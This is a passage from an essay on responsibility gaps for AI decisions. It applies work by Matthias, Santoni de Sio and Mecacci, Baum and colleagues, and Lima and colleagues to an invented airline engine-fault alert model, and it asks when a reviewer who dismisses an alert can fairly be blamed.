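1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if he or she had enough control over it. That requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies what it will do, and whoever operates it within that specification accepts responsibility. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
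3. A machine that learns can change its own rules during use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Often no human expert can supervise the machine, because it works too fast, has information the expert lacks, or would cost too much to supervise.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that society must find a way to deal with harms that nobody is responsible for, or it will blame people for things they could not control. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, so he thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

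The third step applies only partly to an aircraft maintenance model. A frozen model does not change during use, and the airline can test it beforehand. But Matthias also points out that nobody can inspect a neural network to see what it has failed to learn. A supplier may know that its model misses one fault in ten without knowing which faults it will miss.

The fourth step does not fit the dismissed alert, because an expert did review it. Matthias considers expert review in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He calls it the "trivial solution" and rejects it, arguing that nobody would need the machine if every one could have its own expert.

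This is wrong for maintenance. The invented airline's reviewers spend 15 minutes on each alert, or about 130 hours a year on 518 alerts. Reviewing all 100,000 flights at that rate would take 25,000 hours. The model is useful because it lets experts concentrate on a small share of flights. The gap argument is therefore weak for an alert that a reviewer dismissed. It is much stronger for the two failing engines a year that raise no alert, because reviewing every flight would take too long.

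### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four, which the table applies to the dismissed alert:

| Gap | What is missing | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The reviewer has a good excuse, and so does everyone else |
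| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | The reviewer cannot tell a colleague why the engine scored 0.70 |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to the public | The regulator cannot say why it accepted the airline's use of the model |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able to carry it out | The supplier's developers never ask what a reviewer needs to know |

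A SHAP chart mainly helps with moral accountability, because it gives the reviewer something to say about the score. It does not prompt developers to consider reviewers' needs or show why the regulator accepted the model.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary to close responsibility gaps. It is not sufficient because a system may be understandable only afterwards, to a few specialists with plenty of time. An investigator with the stored model and a month to study it will understand the alert far better than a reviewer could in 15 minutes, so it would be unfair to judge the reviewer by what the investigator learned.

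Explainability is not necessary for someone to be responsible, because people can be culpable for choosing to rely on something they know they cannot predict. Examples include a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission where it kills civilians, and a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. By the same reasoning, the lack of an explanation would not excuse an airline manager who cancelled inspections because of a model that nobody could explain.

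### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Companies and bureaucracies created culpability gaps long before AI did. When many people contribute to a harm, it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in a 1996 essay about "eroding accountability in computerized societies", as quoted in *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021).

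*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cases where investigators cannot find out who is responsible from cases where nobody is responsible. The paper describes two ways the second kind of case can arise, and both are possible with maintenance alerts.

In one case, each action would have been harmless by itself. Suppose the supplier's retraining lowers the engine's score from 0.70 to 0.64, and the airline separately raises the alert threshold from 0.60 to 0.66. Either change alone would still have allowed an alert, but together they prevent it.

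In the other case, either change alone would have prevented the alert. If the retraining lowers the score to 0.55 and the threshold rises to 0.75, the supplier and the airline can each truthfully say that there would have been no alert even without its own change. A SHAP chart of the new score would not resolve either case. The investigator would need to find out when both changes were made and who approved them, and then ask whether each person should have checked what the other was doing.

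Baum and colleagues think that putting a person in charge of each decision reduces the problem, because at least one candidate for responsibility is then easy to identify. But being easy to identify also puts that person at risk of taking the blame for an automated system that he or she barely controlled. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

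Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a possible example. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator in the car, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider this too simple, because Uber had chosen to use public roads to test features that were not yet safe, and Arizona's authorities had allowed it to attract technology companies. They conclude that Uber and the authorities also seem to bear some moral blame and owe the victim's family an explanation.

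An operator with seconds to react has much less chance to prevent a failure than a reviewer with two days. The reviewer in the invented engine example could have phoned the hangar and asked someone to check the new sensor. A reviewer whose name is on a dismissed alert is in a moral crumple zone only if they had no realistic chance to prevent the failure.

### The case for explanations

Baum and colleagues argue that an explanation can give a reviewer that chance. They start from the epistemic condition, a common view in philosophy that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, including the action's probable consequences. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution.

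Their main example is Herbert, a personnel manager who uses hiring software. The software ranks a Black woman called April too low because of her race and gender, and Herbert rejects her. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her unless the software shows him what influenced the ranking. Schmidt, a co-author of the longer paper, adds in *That wasn’t me!* that recruiters who see such an explanation and still follow the recommendation can be held accountable for it.

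Baum and colleagues then consider a case in which Herbert would have put April in the top three but the software leaves her out. The software may be biased, or it may have found that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If Herbert can't tell which, his decision is arbitrary whether he follows the software or overrides it. Baum and colleagues argue that he needs the software's reasons so that he can compare them with his own.

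The invented reviewer is in a similar position. The reviewer knowingly dismisses an alert but may be unable to know that this leaves a failing engine in service. If the screen shows only the score of 0.70, the reviewer might reasonably not realise how much the alert depends on the new temperature sensor. If the screen also shows temperature as the largest contribution, the reviewer has a specific reason to check whether the sensor is accurate. Not checking is then a clear mistake for which the reviewer can fairly be blamed.

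This supports Baum and colleagues' argument, although an explanation will rarely let a reviewer know that an engine is failing. At the airline's original threshold, 18 alerts a year are true and about 500 are false. Suppose a pattern in the SHAP chart appears with 60% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones. The reviewer would see it about 11 times a year on failing engines and 100 times on healthy ones. The pattern would raise the chance of a real fault from 1 in 29 to about 1 in 10, so the engine would still probably be healthy.

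The reviewer would therefore be responsible for taking a risk, not for knowingly leaving a failing engine on the aircraft. The epistemic condition allows for this because it covers probable consequences. But the airline would need to tell its reviewers how much risk they may accept. It can't fairly let each reviewer decide and then blame whoever happened to dismiss the one true alert out of ten.

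Unlike Herbert, the reviewer can also order a physical inspection. If the reviewer disagrees with the model and cannot tell which judgment is right, that uncertainty is a reason to inspect. A reviewer who dismisses an alert without ordering an inspection can be at fault even if the alert came with no explanation. This is consistent with the view of Baum and colleagues, who claim only that explanations are one good way to make someone responsible.

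### How an explanation can misplace blame

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations can work against accountability. It focuses on explanations that software such as SHAP adds after a decision, and describes two ways blame could shift away from developers.

Explanations may lead people to blame the software itself. People often judge others by their reasons for acting, and a system that displays reasons may seem to have acted on them, and may also seem more capable than it is.

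People who receive an explanation may also be blamed, because it makes them appear to have control. For example, a bank's software might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because they had too little collateral. The applicant now seems to know what to change, but may be unable to get more collateral. Lima and colleagues add that developers could exploit both effects, since they choose what the explanation contains.

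Their argument is mainly about people who are subject to a decision, such as the loan applicant. They only briefly mention the software's users, noting that users may absorb responsibility from designers because they are closer to the harmful decision. It is plausible to extend the argument to a reviewer. After the engine failure, the supplier could point out that the screen had shown temperature as the main reason for the alert. That would be fair if the reviewer could have checked the sensor. But if the reviewer had two minutes and no way to contact the hangar, the chart only made the reviewer appear to have control.

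The supplier's defence would also draw attention away from its own choices. The supplier chose the SHAP baseline and the screen layout, and it may have known that reviewers misread the chart. Lima and colleagues recommend testing explanations with the people who will use them, and designing them not to present the software as an agent. An alert that reads "I have detected a problem" would be a poor choice by that standard. Lima and colleagues also prefer models that people can understand directly, because developers then have to think about explanation while building them.

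### Experiments on blame

Several of the same researchers then tested how explanations affect blame in three experiments with 1,153 people in total (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023, *Blaming Humans and Machines*). Participants read a short story about a harmful decision by an AI system, then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and its user deserved.

In the first experiment, 209 Americans read about a company whose AI system rejected a job applicant, Taylor. One group saw no explanation, another read that the system rejected her because she lacked experience, and a third read that it rejected her because she was a woman. The explanation about experience did not detectably change how much participants blamed the system, the developer or the company. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the system.

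In the second experiment, 406 people read about a hospital whose AI system classified a patient, Taylor, as non-critical even though she had symptoms of a heart attack. The explanations varied in much the same way. In half the stories, a doctor examined Taylor after eight hours and prescribed medication. In the other half, she died before receiving proper care.

The table shows how much of the variation in blame was associated with each change to the story, after allowing for any other change. The figures are the researchers' effect sizes (partial eta squared) as percentages:

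| Change to the story | AI system | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of explanation, hiring | 1% (not significant) | 17% | 8% |
| Type of explanation, hospital | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Whether the patient died | 2% | 2% | 7% |

The effects of explanation in the table come from what the sexist explanation revealed. Having an explanation did not in itself change how much people blamed anyone. This is evidence against the 2022 prediction that explanations would make people blame the software more. It is equally a problem for the hope that explanations will direct blame towards the right people. Lima and colleagues also cite an early study in which people did blame users less when a machine explained its mistake.

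The third experiment was designed to change how independent the AI system seemed to participants, but their perceptions did not change as intended. Their written answers suggested that how much they blamed the system depended mostly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense at all.

The first experiment found no effect, but it could easily have missed a difference smaller than half a standard deviation. The researchers planned for at least 67 people per group, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Half a standard deviation is about one point on the scale, if ratings of blame varied as much as the participants' ratings of each party's obligations did. The second experiment's similar result is more convincing because its groups were about twice as large.

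None of the experiments tested a moral crumple zone. The AI system made the decisions itself, and the "user" was a company or a hospital, so participants never had an individual reviewer to blame. Researchers could test one by describing a reviewer who dismisses a true alert, showing only half of the participants a SHAP chart, and asking how much blame the reviewer, the manager and the supplier deserve. They would need about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Investigators and airline managers would be better participants than the general public, because their opinions affect what happens to reviewers.

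The effect of the patient's death on blame may matter most for maintenance. The hospital used the same system and made the same choice in both versions of the story, yet people blamed it more when she died. A reviewer who dismisses hundreds of false alerts on thin evidence will probably hear no complaints, and then face severe criticism for dismissing one true alert in the same way. An airline could reduce this bias by asking another engineer to judge the dismissal from its original record, mixed with records of other dismissals, without knowing which engine failed.

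### Organisations that accept responsibility

Some philosophers think the debate exaggerates the problem, because an organisation can accept responsibility when it decides to use a system. Lima and colleagues describe several versions of this view. Deborah Johnson argues that a responsibility gap can arise only from human choices, such as building a system its designers cannot understand or control. Champagne and Tonkens, writing about military robots, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for them in advance. Some makers of self-driving cars have promised to take responsibility for accidents their cars cause.

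Nyholm and Lang make a similar proposal for opaque AI in health care, though they think responsibility gaps do exist. They want the people involved to voluntarily take on some responsibility, even for harms that are not strictly their fault.

Aviation already works partly like this. After the engine failure, the airline has to answer to the regulator and will probably have to compensate the passengers, whoever did the work. Nobody needs to understand the model's score for that, so in this sense there is no gap.

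Accepting responsibility does not determine who was at fault. The airline can apologise, pay and change its procedures, but it still has to decide whether to discipline the reviewer, retrain the staff or replace the manager who set the workload. It might accept full responsibility in public and quietly dismiss the reviewer. To make these decisions, it needs an account of what each person knew and could do.

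Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that AI will sometimes cause harm for which nobody is culpable, but they do not think this is new or necessarily wrong. A bridge, for example, can collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller consider such harm acceptable if the technology reduces the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

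This works quite well for missed faults. If an airline has done everything feasible to reduce them and still expects two a year, there may be nobody to blame when one happens. It works less well for the dismissed alert, because the airline's tolerance for the model's errors does not excuse a reviewer who skipped an easy check.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller assume an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care with AI. They also worry that engineers would end up setting their own standard. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what is reasonable. Similarly, an airline should not treat a missed-fault rate as acceptable just because the supplier says it is normal for the industry.

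### Conditions for blaming a reviewer fairly

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose that organisations design systems so that at least one person understands what the system can and cannot do, recognises his or her own responsibility for it, and is able to act on that responsibility. For a maintenance reviewer, this leads to five conditions:

| Condition | What to ask about the dismissed alert | Whom to question if the answer is no |
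|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Did the reviewer know what a score of 0.70 meant and how often such alerts were true? | The supplier, and whoever briefed the reviewers |
| Time | Was there enough time to check the new sensor? | The manager who set staffing and deadlines |
| Competence | Could the reviewer tell a bad sensor from a hot engine? | Whoever trained and authorised the reviewer |
| Authority | Could the reviewer keep the aircraft on the ground until someone had checked? | Whoever could overrule the reviewer |
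| Usable explanation | Did the screen correctly show what the alert depended on? | The supplier, and whoever approved the screen |

If all five answers are yes, it is fair to blame the reviewer for not checking the sensor. The supplier or a manager may also be at fault, because blaming one person does not rule out blaming others.

The answers can shift most of the blame away from the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer had forty other alerts waiting. The airline receives about 518 a year, so forty is roughly four weeks' worth. Unless they came in a burst, the managers had weeks to notice the backlog and hire help, while the reviewer had only minutes for each alert.

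The same questions apply to the helicopter G-WNSR, which Engineer A released in 2016. He had the authority to withhold his signature but lacked a usable explanation, because the graph was hard to read and the company's flowchart did not cover it. These conditions suggest that responsibility lies largely with the software's manufacturer and the helicopter's operator. Engineer A's own mistake was to forget about the graph before he signed.

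A usable explanation is probably the easiest of the five conditions to do without. A reviewer with the authority to ground the aircraft can order an inspection without understanding the alert, but a reviewer who lacks that authority can only warn someone else, however good the explanation is. A wrong explanation is worse than none, because it can give the reviewer a credible excuse for a bad decision.

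An airline should check these conditions before it assigns anyone to review alerts. The test described earlier, which uses old cases, could also show whether reviewers have time to find the relevant evidence and can get an aircraft held. An airline that has never checked them has a weak basis for claiming after an accident that the reviewer was in control.

When the system raises no alert for a failing engine, no reviewer is involved, and the same questions apply to the manager who approved the alert threshold. That manager probably had weeks to decide, could demand test results from the supplier, and had the authority to choose a lower threshold or keep the scheduled inspections, so not understanding how the model calculated a particular score would be a poor excuse.
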